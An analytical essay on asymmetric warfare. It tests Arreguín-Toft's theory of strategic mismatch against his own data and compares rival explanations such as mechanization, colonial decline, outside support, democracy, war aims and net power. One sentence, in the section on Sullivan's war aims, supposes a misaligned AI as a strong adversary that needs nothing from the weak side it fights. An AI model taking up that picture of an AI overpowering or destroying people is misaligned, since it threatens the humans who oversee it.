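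The authorities tried to cut off the Viet Cong's support by moving villagers into fortified settlements called strategic hamlets. Corrupt officials stole the programme's money and supplies, and many villagers came to support the Viet Cong. The Phoenix programme, in which American and South Vietnamese forces tracked down and killed or captured Viet Cong leaders, did much more damage to the guerrillas. Vietnam's foreign minister after the war, Nguyen Co Thach, admitted that it had wiped out many communist bases in the South. Arreguín-Toft treats both programmes as mild forms of barbarism and judges that the United States won this part of the war.

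All four results fit his theory, though the last needs some caution. The hamlet programme had largely collapsed by 1964, before American combat troops arrived, so it doesn't really belong to the war he describes. He suggests Phoenix may have provoked the North into launching the Tet offensive too early, but Phoenix was barely under way when the offensive began in January 1968, so it probably had little effect on the decision.

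Taking the four contests together, Arreguín-Toft argues that the United States had beaten North Vietnam militarily by 1969. But the North refused to make peace. It pulled back some of its troops, reduced the fighting and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal, which happened in 1973. American leaders had encouraged the public to expect a quick victory, and even military success took longer than that.

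Mack would have agreed that American politics ended the war, but Arreguín-Toft explains why the war lasted long enough for that to happen. He also argues that American leaders limited the war mainly because they feared bringing in China, and that the North's determination came from nationalism and anger at the bombing, not from being the weaker side. His account is persuasive on these points, but both theories can explain this war, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

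### Why strong armies kept using the wrong strategy

Arreguín-Toft thinks powerful countries kept fighting guerrillas with conventional armies, despite poor results, because they were preparing for a different war. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as the main threat and expected to fight in Europe, so they built armoured forces modelled on the blitzkrieg. Meanwhile, rebels in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya, the Philippines and Vietnam copied Mao's guerrilla methods, which led to mismatched strategies when the two kinds of force met.

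Arreguín-Toft took part of this idea from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that competition makes states imitate each other's successful methods. Arreguín-Toft thought this imitation happened within regions, so two different models of success spread at the same time.

An army can't easily change its approach once a war has started, because it has spent years buying equipment and training people for one kind of fighting, and its senior officers have built their careers on it. North Vietnam was unusual in having two forces ready, one for conventional battles and one for guerrilla war, and it could shift effort between them faster than the Americans could adapt.

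This explains a slow start better than it explains years of failure. In *Why the weak win wars*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Hartigan (2009) used a model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Hartigan found that a seemingly poor strategy can be rational at the start of a war but not later. In longer wars, the chance of winning was only one influence on what armies did, and Hartigan thought the most important of the others was an army's institutional preference for a certain kind of fighting. Hartigan concluded from American operations in Afghanistan that the US military leaned too far towards direct attack.

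The weak side's advantage therefore depends partly on the strong side failing to adjust, and guerrilla war doesn't make that advantage permanent. The British changed their methods in South Africa within about two years, and the Russians eventually changed theirs in the Caucasus.

### How much of the trend mismatches explain

Arreguín-Toft used his theory to explain why weak sides sometimes win and why they have won more often over time. His evidence for the second claim is that mismatches became more common. Strategies were mismatched in 5.9 percent of asymmetric wars from 1800 to 1849, 10.1 percent from 1850 to 1899, 16.1 percent from 1900 to 1949, and 22.2 percent from 1950 to 1998.

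The share nearly quadrupled but was still small at the end. He doesn't calculate how much of the trend this accounts for, but his figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose weak sides always win 63 percent of mismatched wars and 24 percent of the rest, which are the averages for the whole period. The overall share they win should then be:

- 1800–1849: (0.059 × 63) + (0.941 × 24) = about 26 percent
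- 1950–1998: (0.222 × 63) + (0.778 × 24) = about 33 percent

The increase in mismatches would therefore raise the weak side's share of wins by six to seven percentage points. The share actually rose by about 39 points, from 11.8 to 51.2 percent, so the increase in mismatches explains roughly a sixth of the rise.

Arreguín-Toft's appendix lists both a strategy pairing and an outcome for 169 wars, of which only 22 were mismatched. In a recount of these wars, weak sides won 14 of the 22 and 35 of the other 147. This almost exactly matches his published figures, in which weak sides won 63 percent of mismatched wars and strong sides won 76 percent of the others. So only 14 of the 49 weak-side wins came from mismatched wars.

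The table below sorts the wars by the year they began, so a few fall in different periods from the ones he used.

| War began | Mismatched wars won by weak side | Same-approach wars won by weak side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| 1850–1899 | 3 of 7 | 11 of 62 (18%) |
| 1900–1949 | 2 of 5 | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 1950–1998 | 7 of 8 | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The weak side's success rate in same-approach wars, in the last column, rose from 7 to 40 percent. It should have stayed fairly flat if mismatches had caused the trend. Most of the overall increase happened in wars that the strong side should win according to the theory, so something else must have changed.

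Mismatched strategies seem to have helped weak sides a lot after 1950, when weak sides won seven of the eight wars with a mismatch. But in the half-century before that, they won 40 percent of wars both with and without a mismatch. That period had only five mismatches, so the comparison doesn't prove much, though it shows no sign of an advantage.

Of the twelve same-approach wars that weak sides won after 1950, three were Arab-Israeli wars, in which the smaller side had the more effective army. Three more, in Korea, in Kashmir in 1965 and on the China-Vietnam border in the 1980s, ended without a clear winner. The other six were fought against a foreign ruler or a central government, in Algeria, Cyprus, Vietnam, Eritrea, Afghanistan and Chechnya. These six most resemble the popular idea of the weak defeating the strong, and it is strange to find them among the same-approach wars.

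### Can the coding be trusted?

Arreguín-Toft says in a note that he coded Vietnam as mismatched, but his appendix lists it as a same-approach war, so one of the two must be a mistake. He also lists Algeria, the French war in Indochina and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars in the appendix, and the weak side won all three.

Moving all four wars to the mismatched group makes the theory look better, because weak sides would then have won 69 percent of mismatched wars and 22 percent of the others. But it doesn't change the conclusion about the trend. The larger number of mismatches would still predict a rise in weak-side wins only from about 25 to 35 percent, and in same-approach wars the weak side's share of wins would still rise from 7 percent in the first half-century to 33 percent in the last.

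Algeria and Afghanistan may be in the same-approach group because the French and the Soviets used great brutality against guerrillas. If so, both wars count against the prediction that brutality beats guerrilla war. Arreguín-Toft had already qualified that prediction in the article. He thought attacks on civilians could win the fighting but would always backfire if the aim was to govern the country afterwards. The French relied on torture in Algiers, and news of it strengthened opposition in both France and Algeria.

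Arreguín-Toft went further in 2011, in a comment on the *Small Wars Journal* website. Richardson (2011), in *Book Review*, had praised the theory as well supported, but a reader asked how it could pair guerrilla war with brutality and still recommend restraint. Arreguín-Toft replied that barbarism ought to work in theory but that he had found it didn't in practice. He added that winning over the population is also an indirect strategy, so a strong side can match guerrillas without attacking civilians. This makes the theory more humane and probably more realistic, but it also leaves one of the theory's four predictions in doubt, because in his article he had treated bribes, amnesties and reforms as ways to end a war and kept them out of the pairings.

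Another difficulty is that Arreguín-Toft alone judged which strategy each side had used, and he already had the theory that those judgements would test. For example, many American officers saw the Phoenix programme as a legitimate attack on the enemy's leadership. If it was, the United States succeeded with a direct strategy against guerrillas, which counts against the theory. Arreguín-Toft classed it as an attack on civilians, which makes the same success count in the theory's favour.

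Arreguín-Toft's rule for bombing is more worrying. He counted a bombing campaign that killed civilians as barbarism if the attackers continued it after their own assessments cast serious doubt on whether it was working. A failing campaign was therefore more likely to get the label that predicts failure. The effect on his results is probably limited, because nearly all of his 22 mismatched wars were revolts or guerrilla wars in which bombing played little or no part.

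Arreguín-Toft argues that his rule of recording only the last pairing of strategies in each war made his theory harder to confirm, because strong sides have more resources to change a failing strategy, and the rule hides some of their earlier failures. The wider gap he found between individual pairings supports him. But in some wars the rule helps his theory. In the South African war, the British fought guerrillas with conventional methods for a time, then won after they began targeting civilians. The rule makes this a same-approach war that the strong side won, as he predicted, while classifying it by the earlier period would have made it a mismatched war that the strong side won, contrary to his prediction.

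Arreguín-Toft published his list, so others can check it. He recorded no pairing of strategies for 27 of the 197 wars, often because nobody had written down how the two sides fought. Four of these are African wars that weak sides won after 1950, in Tunisia, Morocco, Cameroon and Angola. Some of the four may have been mismatches, which would strengthen his case a little.

Even with better coding, the comparison would still be affected by how weaker sides choose their strategies. A movement with mountains to hide in and villages willing to feed it is more likely to try guerrilla war than one without them, and also more likely to win. Some of the difference between 24 and 63 percent may therefore come from terrain and popular support rather than from the mismatch in strategies.

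Arreguín-Toft's evidence provides a partial reply. Defenders who could fight as guerrillas don't always do so. After the Prussians defeated its army in 1870, France had sanctuary and popular support, and its leaders seriously considered a guerrilla war, but they surrendered when they were about to lose Paris. Armies also often fight as they were trained to, with little regard for the particular war. To the extent that they choose a strategy out of habit, their choice doesn't depend on their chances of success. This reply works better for large professional armies than for rebels, who usually have fewer habits to overcome and more reason to think about where they can hide.

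Finally, the sample is small. The weak side won 14 of 22 mismatched wars, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 43 and 80 percent, even if each war was a fair and independent test. If historians decided that the strong side had won just three of those 14, the weak side's success rate would fall to 50 percent.

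## Rival explanations of the trend, 2003 to 2013

The spread of mismatched strategies accounts for only around a sixth of the rise in weak-side victories. Other political scientists have tried to explain the rest by changes in armies, the decline of empires, geography, foreign help and democracy. Most of them studied insurgencies, in which rebels fight an incumbent, either a government or an occupying power. The incumbent is usually much stronger, but these researchers didn't require the ten-to-one gap that Arreguín-Toft did.

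### Armies that lost touch with civilians

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, attributed the trend to motor vehicles. They studied 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought mainly as guerrillas. These wars are more alike than those on Arreguín-Toft's list, which mixes guerrilla campaigns with conventional wars and urban revolts.

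Great powers won about 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 percent after it. Other states did almost the same, winning 80 percent before and 33 percent after. Lyall and Wilson count a win only if the incumbent destroyed the insurgency or ended the war without making political concessions, so some of the wars that states did not win ended in compromise. For example, Djibouti's government ended a rebellion in 1994 by giving two rebel leaders cabinet seats, which counts as a draw.

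The early figures may still make rebellion look safer than it was. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies from before 1900 but are sure they missed some, especially where an army destroyed the rebels and their whole society. Such societies left few records, so the missing wars are probably the ones that went worst for the weaker side.

Until the First World War, most armies foraged, buying, requisitioning or stealing food and fodder from the people around them. To do this they had to learn the local languages and find out who had power and who hated whom. Foraging armies were often brutal, but they knew enough to choose whom to punish and whom to recruit. A mechanized army gets its fuel and spare parts from far away and lives on large, isolated bases. It also needs so many people to run and repair its machines that it has fewer to send out on foot.

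Lyall and Wilson call the result "information starvation". Soldiers who can't tell guerrillas from bystanders punish both. Staying neutral then no longer keeps villagers safe, and joining the guerrillas may protect them better. In Deitchman's equations, regular troops lose to smaller numbers of guerrillas because they can't see whom to shoot. Lyall and Wilson explain why a richer army might have even more trouble identifying its targets.

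Their statistics account for the incumbent's power and political system, foreign help for the rebels, and several other factors. They put the fall in a state's probability of winning after 1917 at 89 percent, but the margin of error reaches 155 percent, and a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The coefficient behind that figure is more plausible. It implies that a state's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of not winning) fell to about a sixth of their earlier level, which would turn an 81 percent chance of winning into roughly 42 percent.

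Many other things changed around 1917, and Lyall and Wilson admit that the date is a crude measure, so they also compared armies after 1917 with one another. The most mechanized quarter had between 11 and 108 soldiers for each armoured vehicle, and the least mechanized quarter had more than 834. Moving from the least to the most mechanized quarter cut a state's chance of winning by about half, though the true figure could be from 7 to 89 percent. More mechanized armies did worse even within the same decade, so other changes over time cannot easily explain the result.

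States that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars after 1945, while the others won 41 of 103. This comparison is less convincing because governments may send large helicopter fleets to wars that are already going badly.

Before 1918, more powerful states were more likely to beat insurgents than less powerful states were. After that, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance, though it reappears in one analysis limited to wars since 1945. This doesn't mean that the gap between the two sides had stopped mattering, because nearly all these states were far stronger than the rebels they fought. The comparison is mostly between states with large advantages and states with very large ones.

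If machines do so much harm, it is puzzling that armies kept them. Lyall and Wilson think they did so because tanks became a sign of being a modern state. The United States and the Soviet Union rebuilt their allies' armies to resemble their own, and poor countries with serious rebellions, such as Angola and Yemen, bought at least as many armoured vehicles per soldier as the industrial powers had. Arreguín-Toft thought competition made armies imitate each other. Lyall and Wilson doubt this, because mechanization sped up after 1945, when states had become much less likely to be conquered.

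### Two American divisions in Iraq

The statistics can't show that mechanized armies lacked information. To look for direct evidence, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had 17,000 soldiers and 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles. The 101st Air Assault Division had 20,000 soldiers and only 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured Humvees.

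The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot and many with Iraqi forces. The 4th belonged to a task force of 35,000 soldiers that sent out about 169 a day, mostly in vehicles that the soldiers rarely left. Relative to its size, the 101st patrolled at least twice as often, and it had almost twice as many Iraqis to watch over.

Iraqis gave the 101st Airborne Division no tips in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January. The division arrested an average of eleven people a day, compared with thirty-three for the 4th Infantry Division. The army's inspector general found that the 4th was seizing whole villages because its soldiers couldn't work out who mattered. The 101st recorded about five attacks a day, while American divisions in Iraq averaged about twenty-five and the 4th had the highest known rate of any division.

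In the small city of Sharqat, a river separated the two divisions' areas. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern side on foot, while the 4th made short, occasional visits by vehicle to the western side, where crime and insurgent activity grew. The mayor repeatedly asked the occupation authorities to put the whole city under the 101st, but they refused.

The comparison between the 4th Infantry Division and the 101st Airborne Division calls for caution. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many people had lost power and jobs when he fell. Much of the evidence comes from the 101st's own records and from 25 soldiers and marines, and Wilson had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans. The 101st also had 161 helicopters and the 4th had 96, although helicopters are associated with defeat in the statistical study. Foot patrols therefore seem to have mattered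 more than the number of machines.

The success was also fragile. Iraqis gave fewer tips when they realised that the 101st was about to leave, because they didn't yet trust its replacements. In November 2004, months after the division left, insurgents overran much of Mosul, the largest city in its area.

The 101st lost 84 soldiers during its tour and the 4th lost 34. A strong side can learn who its enemies are if it accepts more deaths among its own troops. The weak side's protection therefore depends partly on how much the strong side values its soldiers' lives.

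### Later tests of the mechanization argument

Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, tested whether mechanized armies kill more civilians, as they should if information starvation leaves them unable to tell civilians from rebels. Using conflicts from 1989 to 2016, he compared armoured vehicles per hundred ground soldiers with the number of civilians each side deliberately killed per year. Governments with more mechanized armies did not clearly kill more civilians. His best estimate was about 80 fewer deaths, but it was too uncertain to rule out an increase.

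Rebels, however, killed between 190 and 590 more civilians a year when they faced a heavily mechanized army than when they faced one with no armour, depending on how Mehrl set up the analysis. He thinks armour makes governments stronger in battle, which wins over civilians who want to be on the winning side, and that rebels then use terror to keep control. In his view, armies gain about as much from this extra strength as they lose by having less information.

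That is possible, but his results would look the same if mechanization had little effect on information. Mehrl also studied killings rather than who won, so he hasn't overturned Lyall and Wilson's main result. By Mehrl's account, Smith and Toronto rejected the mechanization argument outright in 2010, while Caverley and Sechser in 2017 and Van Wie and Walden in 2022 accepted parts of it. How an army uses its vehicles may matter as much as how many it has.

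### The end of colonial politics

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argued that the politics around these wars had changed but the wars themselves had not fundamentally changed, so it was a mistake to look for a military cause. Nineteenth-century colonial powers had determined governments at home, plenty of local allies, and the freedom to choose their fights, and other great powers tolerated conquest. By the late twentieth century, they had lost most of these advantages.

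His main example of the earlier period is Britain's wars against the Xhosa in southern Africa. The British government kept sending money and supplies, and no rival European power armed the Xhosa. The British recruited African soldiers and police who knew the country. They also made deals with some clans, which left them free to concentrate on others.

A century later, colonies brought in less money and the public cared less about keeping them. The United Nations treated self-government as the normal future for a colony, and rebels could get help from abroad. Local people had less reason to work with a foreign ruler who might soon leave. A government could decline to conquer a new territory, but it lost prestige if it gave up fighting a rebellion in a territory it already held.

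MacDonald tested the argument against insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, he found that colonial insurgencies after 1918 were significantly more likely to end in the incumbent's defeat. Colonial powers also did better in new colonies than in old ones, which fits his claim about choosing fights. They did worse in places that had been more developed before colonization, where he thinks a less divided population offered fewer allies. As he predicted, empires that were still expanding won more often, and so did incumbents at times when the leading powers held many colonies, but neither result was statistically significant once he included all his other factors.

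The finding about 1918 fits both MacDonald's explanation and Lyall and Wilson's, because armies began to mechanize at almost the same time. Lyall and Wilson's own results give MacDonald's explanation stronger support. Before 1918, foreign occupiers did no worse against insurgents than home governments did. Afterwards, an occupier's odds of winning were about a third of a home government's. Home governments had tanks and trucks too, so mechanization alone doesn't explain why foreigners fared worse, but a growing refusal to accept foreign rule would.

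Colonial politics can't be the whole explanation either. States that weren't great powers also saw their win rate fall, from 80 percent of their wars to 33 percent, and many of them were fighting their own citizens. Lyall and Wilson found that being newly independent made no clear difference, which counts against blaming the decline on weak new states. Both changes probably hurt incumbents, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

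MacDonald has a similar objection to Arreguín-Toft and doesn't think poor strategy caused the decline. He has a point, because on Arreguín-Toft's list, weak sides came to win far more often even in wars without a mismatch in strategy. A change in the politics of empire could have helped rebels regardless of how the two sides fought.

Guerrilla methods don't seem to win wars by themselves. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that incumbents tend to win irregular civil wars, in which rebels fight as guerrillas, while rebels more often win conventional ones. That may be because rebels who can raise a conventional army are stronger to begin with. But irregular wars also last significantly longer, so guerrilla fighting may do more to help a weak side survive than to help it win.

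If MacDonald is right, weak sides in general should also take less hope from the trend. Many rebels won because empires had become unprofitable and embarrassing to keep. A weak side would have less chance against an enemy that still wanted the territory and didn't care what anyone thought.

### Terrain and distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962 that armies grow weaker as they move away from home. In the simplest version of his idea, a country loses the same amount of strength with each kilometre:

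strength at distance *s* = *H* − *c* · *s*

Here *H* is the country's strength at home and *c* is the amount it loses per kilometre. Suppose a great power has a strength of 100 at home and loses 1 for every 100 kilometres. At 8,000 kilometres it has 20 left, so it could not conquer a defender with a strength of 25 on its own ground, even though the great power's strength at home is four times the defender's.

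Better transport makes *c* smaller, so distance should protect the weak less than it used to. Lyall and Wilson's results are consistent with this. Before 1918, states did somewhat worse when they fought further from their capitals, although the evidence is weak. After 1918, distance made almost no difference.

Rough terrain is a more complicated case, because some of the best-known evidence is directly about why wars start, not who wins them. James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that civil wars were more likely to begin in mountainous countries. They thought mountains helped small groups of rebels hide from the government.

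Lyall and Wilson found no sign that high ground improved outcomes for insurgents. But they measured roughness by averaging five altitude readings from the area of the fighting. That method would rate a high, flat plain as rough and the swamps of Vietnam's Mekong Delta, where guerrillas hid for years, as easy terrain. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the value of altitude than against the value of hiding places.

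Both findings could be true even if the measure were perfect. Suppose people in flat country rebel only when a foreign power promises help, while people in the mountains rebel even without such a promise. The mountain rebels might then win no more often than the others, because they have less help. Yet without the mountains, they might not have survived long enough to appear in the data. Lyall and Wilson's minimum of 1,000 battle deaths excludes groups that the state crushed quickly, which are the groups that had nowhere to hide.

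### Help from outside

Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, argued in *Beating Goliath* (2007) that weak sides rarely win without foreign help. The American revolutionaries had France, and North Vietnam had China and the Soviet Union. But a list of winners who had help can't show that help made them win unless we also know how many losers had it.

Lyall and Wilson's data include insurgencies that lost, and they broadly support Record on the importance of outside help. Lyall and Wilson gave each insurgency one point if it received money or weapons from abroad, and another if it could shelter in a neighbouring country. In wars from 1918 to 2005, a state's odds of winning against rebels with both were about a fifth of its odds against rebels with neither. Moving from the least to the most mechanized army had a smaller effect, cutting the odds to about two-fifths. Outside help also mattered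 before 1918, so its effect isn't a product of modern politics alone.

Some of this effect may be reverse causation, because foreign governments prefer to back rebels who already look likely to succeed. The scoring also makes it impossible to separate the effect of weapons from that of shelter. But shelter across a border could help explain why altitude seems to matter so little, since guerrillas on flat ground can be as safe as those in the mountains if the enemy won't follow them into a neighboring country.

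*Paths to Victory* (2013), a RAND study of 71 insurgencies from the Second World War to 2010, reached a related conclusion. In its main set of cases, every government that won had cut the rebels' supply of recruits, weapons, money, information or shelter. Where those things came from mattered less than whether they kept coming, so a foreign sponsor could make up for a lack of popularity at home. Cutting supplies did not guarantee victory, since some unsuccessful governments had also done it.

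Arreguín-Toft found that weak sides without outside support were still about three times as likely to win when strategies were mismatched, so foreign aid alone doesn't explain the effect of the mismatch. This result conflicts with Record less than it seems to, because it compares unsupported weak sides only with one another. Three times a small chance may still be small, so the result doesn't show that a weak side can do without aid. Outside support is therefore best seen as a very large advantage but not a requirement.

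### Democracy and brutality

In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom gave a different reason why powerful countries give up. He argued that states can beat insurgents if they are brutal enough, but that in a democracy, educated middle-class voters object both to losing their own soldiers and to killing the enemy's civilians. The government can't both satisfy these voters and fight brutally enough to win, so it eventually withdraws. His main cases were France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam.

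All three are democracies that failed, so this evidence has a weakness similar to Mack's. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, pointed out that most research on the question looked only at democracies and so couldn't show whether dictatorships did any better. The studies also didn't control for other differences between the two kinds of government that might affect the result.

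Zhukov's unpublished draft *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000* (2007) compared democracies with non-democracies across 191 insurgencies and found that democracies had been more successful. It used two definitions of success. The easier one required the state to break the insurgents' ability to keep fighting, with no revival within two years. States met it in 107 cases, and democratic institutions seemed to help. The harder one also required five years of relative peace and unchallenged government authority. States met it in only 32 cases, and their wealth and military resources predicted success much better than their political system did.

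These figures also matter for survival because defeated insurgents, or others like them, often remained a problem. In 75 of the 107 cases where a state had broken an insurgency, it still failed to secure the territory for five years. Zhukov based many of these judgements on his own reading of the histories, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the size of the gap.

Lyall and Wilson found no reliable effect of democracy over the whole period. After 1945, more democratic states did slightly worse, but this could reflect differences between harsh dictatorships and milder ones, because stable democracies did not stand out when examined separately. It is also unclear why Merom's mechanism would begin only in 1945, since many countries had educated voters long before then.

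Merom claimed that democracies will not escalate, but Alexander Downes argued in 2006 that they do attack civilians when they become desperate and think doing so will end the war quickly. Britain, for example, had an elected government when it put Boer families in concentration camps. The restraint that protects a weak side may therefore disappear once that side starts to do well.

Merom may still be right that a long war hurts a democracy's chances. Democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts, according to *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025). Voters might lose patience, as Mack and Merom both thought. But difficult wars also tend to last longer, so the pattern doesn't prove that delay itself causes defeat.

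### The causes compared

Of the causes in this table, outside support has the most consistent evidence about who wins. The last column gives the conditions under which each cause could help a weak side.

| Cause | Evidence | When it helps the weak side |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy mismatch | Arreguín-Toft: weak sides won 63% of mismatched wars and 24% of the others, but some of his coding is doubtful | The strong side looks for battles, the weak side can avoid them, and the strong side is slow to adapt |
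| Unequal stakes | Mack: case studies, mostly of wars the strong side lost | The strong side can afford to lose, and the weak side survives long enough for opposition to grow |
| Lack of local information | Lyall and Wilson: more mechanized armies won less often. Mehrl: no clear effect on how many civilians armies kill | The weak side lives among people who look the same to the enemy and don't inform on it |
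| Decline of colonial rule | MacDonald: colonial powers lost more often after 1918. Lyall and Wilson: foreign occupiers did worse only after 1918 | The strong side is foreign, needs local allies, and gains little by staying |
| Rough terrain | Fearon and Laitin: more civil wars *start* in mountainous countries. Lyall and Wilson: altitude had no clear effect on *outcomes* | The enemy can't search the hiding places |
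| Distance | Boulding: theory. Lyall and Wilson: a weak effect on outcomes before 1918 and almost none since | The strong side has to bring its forces from far away, and transport is costly |
| Outside support | Lyall and Wilson: a large effect on outcomes both before and after 1918. RAND: winning governments cut the rebels' supplies | A sponsor is willing to help, and the strong side can't cut off the help or won't attack its source |
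| Democratic restraint | Merom: three democracies that failed. Zhukov: democracies did better overall. Downes: desperate democracies attack civilians | Leaders answer to people who object to the war, and they aren't desperate |

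## What the strong side wanted, and the wars of 2007 to 2026

The explanations so far concern how each side fights, where it fights and who helps it. Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, examined what the strong side wanted. She argued that superior strength is very useful for some aims and much less useful for others.

### Aims that force alone can achieve

A strong enough army can seize a province or drive out a government without the enemy's cooperation. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 and had the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in custody two weeks later. Other aims require people on the weak side to do something, such as stop arming rebels or obey a new government. The strong side can punish refusal, but the weak side decides how much punishment it will accept. Keeping a friendly government in power against a rebellion falls between the two, because an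 army can kill rebels but can't force villagers to report them.

Sullivan's theory is mainly about mistakes. A strong state wouldn't start a limited war if it knew the war would cost more than the aim was worth, so it must sometimes get the cost wrong. Before the war, it can count the enemy's soldiers and tanks fairly well, but it can't easily tell how much the enemy is willing to suffer. That ignorance doesn't matter much if force alone can achieve the aim, but when the aim depends on the enemy giving in, the cost depends mostly on how much the enemy is willing to suffer.

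Sullivan tested this on 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which a major power fought a weaker opponent. Her statistical model gave the United States a 93 percent chance of pushing Iraq's army out of Kuwait in the Gulf War of 1991, and the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan. For the Iraq war that began in 2003, it gave the United States about a 70 percent chance of toppling Saddam Hussein but only about a 25 percent chance of achieving its aims afterwards. The model would be expected to do well on the older wars, because she built it using wars like them.

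According to the Scholars Strategy Network profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a 2008 follow-up article found that interventions with aims that brute force could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. When the aim depended on the target's compliance, interventions lasted 36 months on average and succeeded less than half the time.

This helps explain why some asymmetric wars are short, which Mack's theory could not do. The war in Panama was short because the United States could take what it wanted.

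Sullivan's evidence has limits. Governments often have several aims and change them during a war, so someone has to judge which one counts. A losing government may also start to describe its aim more modestly. Because her data begin after 1945, they can't show whether strong sides came to lose more often because they switched from seizing land to trying to change how other countries behaved. Such a shift would fit the end of colonial conquest, although colonial powers had always needed obedience as well as land. For example, France took the city of Algiers in a few weeks in 1830 and then spent decades subduing the rest of Algeria.

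The theory implies that a weak side's resolve protects it mainly when the enemy needs something from that side, and a misaligned AI might not need anything from it.

### Net power

In some apparent upsets, the winner may not have been the weaker side. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argued that the usual measures of power mislead because they count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to keep itself going. Population is the clearest case. More people can produce more and fill a larger army, but the country also has to feed, police and govern them.

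Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of goods a year. One has 100 people, the other has 20, and each person needs 0.8 units a year to live. The first country has 20 units left over, and the second has 84. Their total output is equal, but the second can spend about four times as much on a war.

Nobody has good records of these costs going back two centuries, so as a stand-in Beckley multiplied a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, by its GDP per person. This favours countries that produce a lot with few people. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice the size of Britain's, but that income per person was six times as high in Britain. Beckley's formula makes Britain about three times as powerful as China, which fits the outcomes of their nineteenth-century wars much better than GDP alone does.

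Arreguín-Toft's formula does almost the opposite. It rates a country as stronger for having many poor people, which is why Japan and Israel are weak sides on his list.

His appendix allows a rough correction for this. It gives strategies and outcomes for 38 wars that began from 1950 on, and weak sides won 19 of them, or 50 percent. Without the three Arab-Israeli wars, they won 16 of 35, or 46 percent. If the three wars that ended without a clear winner also stop counting as weak-side wins, the total falls to 13 of 35, or 37 percent. A full correction would need GDP figures for every rebel movement, and most don't have any. But this rough one suggests that measurement errors and generous scoring account for perhaps a third of the late twentieth-century upsets.

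A better measure of power removes Israel and Japan from the list of surprising winners, but it makes the remaining wins, such as Vietnam's, harder to explain. Arreguín-Toft put the American side at about 53 times the strength of North Vietnam. On Maddison's figures, Beckley's formula puts the United States at more than a thousand times the strength of the whole of Vietnam in 1965.

### The wars that nobody fought

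A list of wars leaves out every weak side that gave in without fighting. In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed. The following summer it occupied and annexed them. It had also demanded land and a naval base from Finland, which refused. The Soviet army attacked, and Finland lost about a tenth of its territory and some 25,000 soldiers but kept its independence. All four small countries faced much the same threat, but a list of wars would include only Finland and omit the three that lost their independence.

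An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a hundred weak countries receive threats. Fifty would win a war half the time, and the other fifty would win one time in ten. If all of them fight, weak sides win 30 of 100 wars. If 40 of the countries with poor chances give in instead, the remaining 10 win one war and the fifty with better chances win 25. Weak sides then win 26 of 60 wars, or 43 percent, which makes weak countries look much safer even though none has become stronger.

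A rising win rate could therefore mean that weak sides got better at knowing when to give up, but there is no obvious sign that they did. If anything, the rise in rebellions against colonial rule after 1945 suggests that more weak sides were willing to fight.

Strong sides also choose their wars, which biases the record in the other direction. They tend not to attack countries that look too dangerous to fight, so some of the safest weak sides never enter the data. Fearon (2002) showed in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* how such choices distort research on deterrent threats. A state that looks very strong frightens off most challengers, and the few who challenge it anyway are unusually determined. Its threats may then seem to fail often because it had already deterred everyone else.

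Weak countries don't always give in, either. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, noted that threats against much weaker opponents often fail. He argues that a country that yields once may seem easy to coerce and invite further demands. A strong state could offset this by asking for less or offering something in return, but it tends to misjudge how much the weaker side would lose by yielding. The Soviet Union offered Finland land in exchange, and the Finns still refused. The Soviet annexation of the Baltic states the next year suggests the Finns were right to worry that one concession would lead to more.

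Strength may still help a state in bargaining, despite these failed threats. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, states choose their demands strategically, so those whose threats succeed more often may be less willing to accept the losses of war. A strong state that asks for a lot can fail more often than a weak state that asks for little, and still get more in total.

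Because both sides choose when to fight, we can't be certain whether the recorded wars make weak sides look safer or less safe than they are. For rebels and small states facing an enemy who has already decided to act, the first bias is probably larger. The 51.2 percent figure also comes largely from weak sides that could choose to fight only when their chances were good, which a defender can't do if its enemy won't accept surrender.

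### Three peoples who faced destruction or total defeat

The Murids in the Caucasus had nearly everything a weak side needs, according to the theories. Gammer explains in *Empire and Mountains* that mountains and forests are among the hardest terrain for an invading army. They kept the Russians from fighting the pitched battles at which a regular army excels. The Murids' leader, Shamil, said he was glad his roads were terrible because they kept the tsar's armies out. Russian columns moving through the forests had to surround themselves with sharpshooters, in a formation the soldiers called "carrying the column in a box." By Arreguín-Toft's estimate, the war killed well over half a million people, and Russia gained little from it except a quieter southern border.

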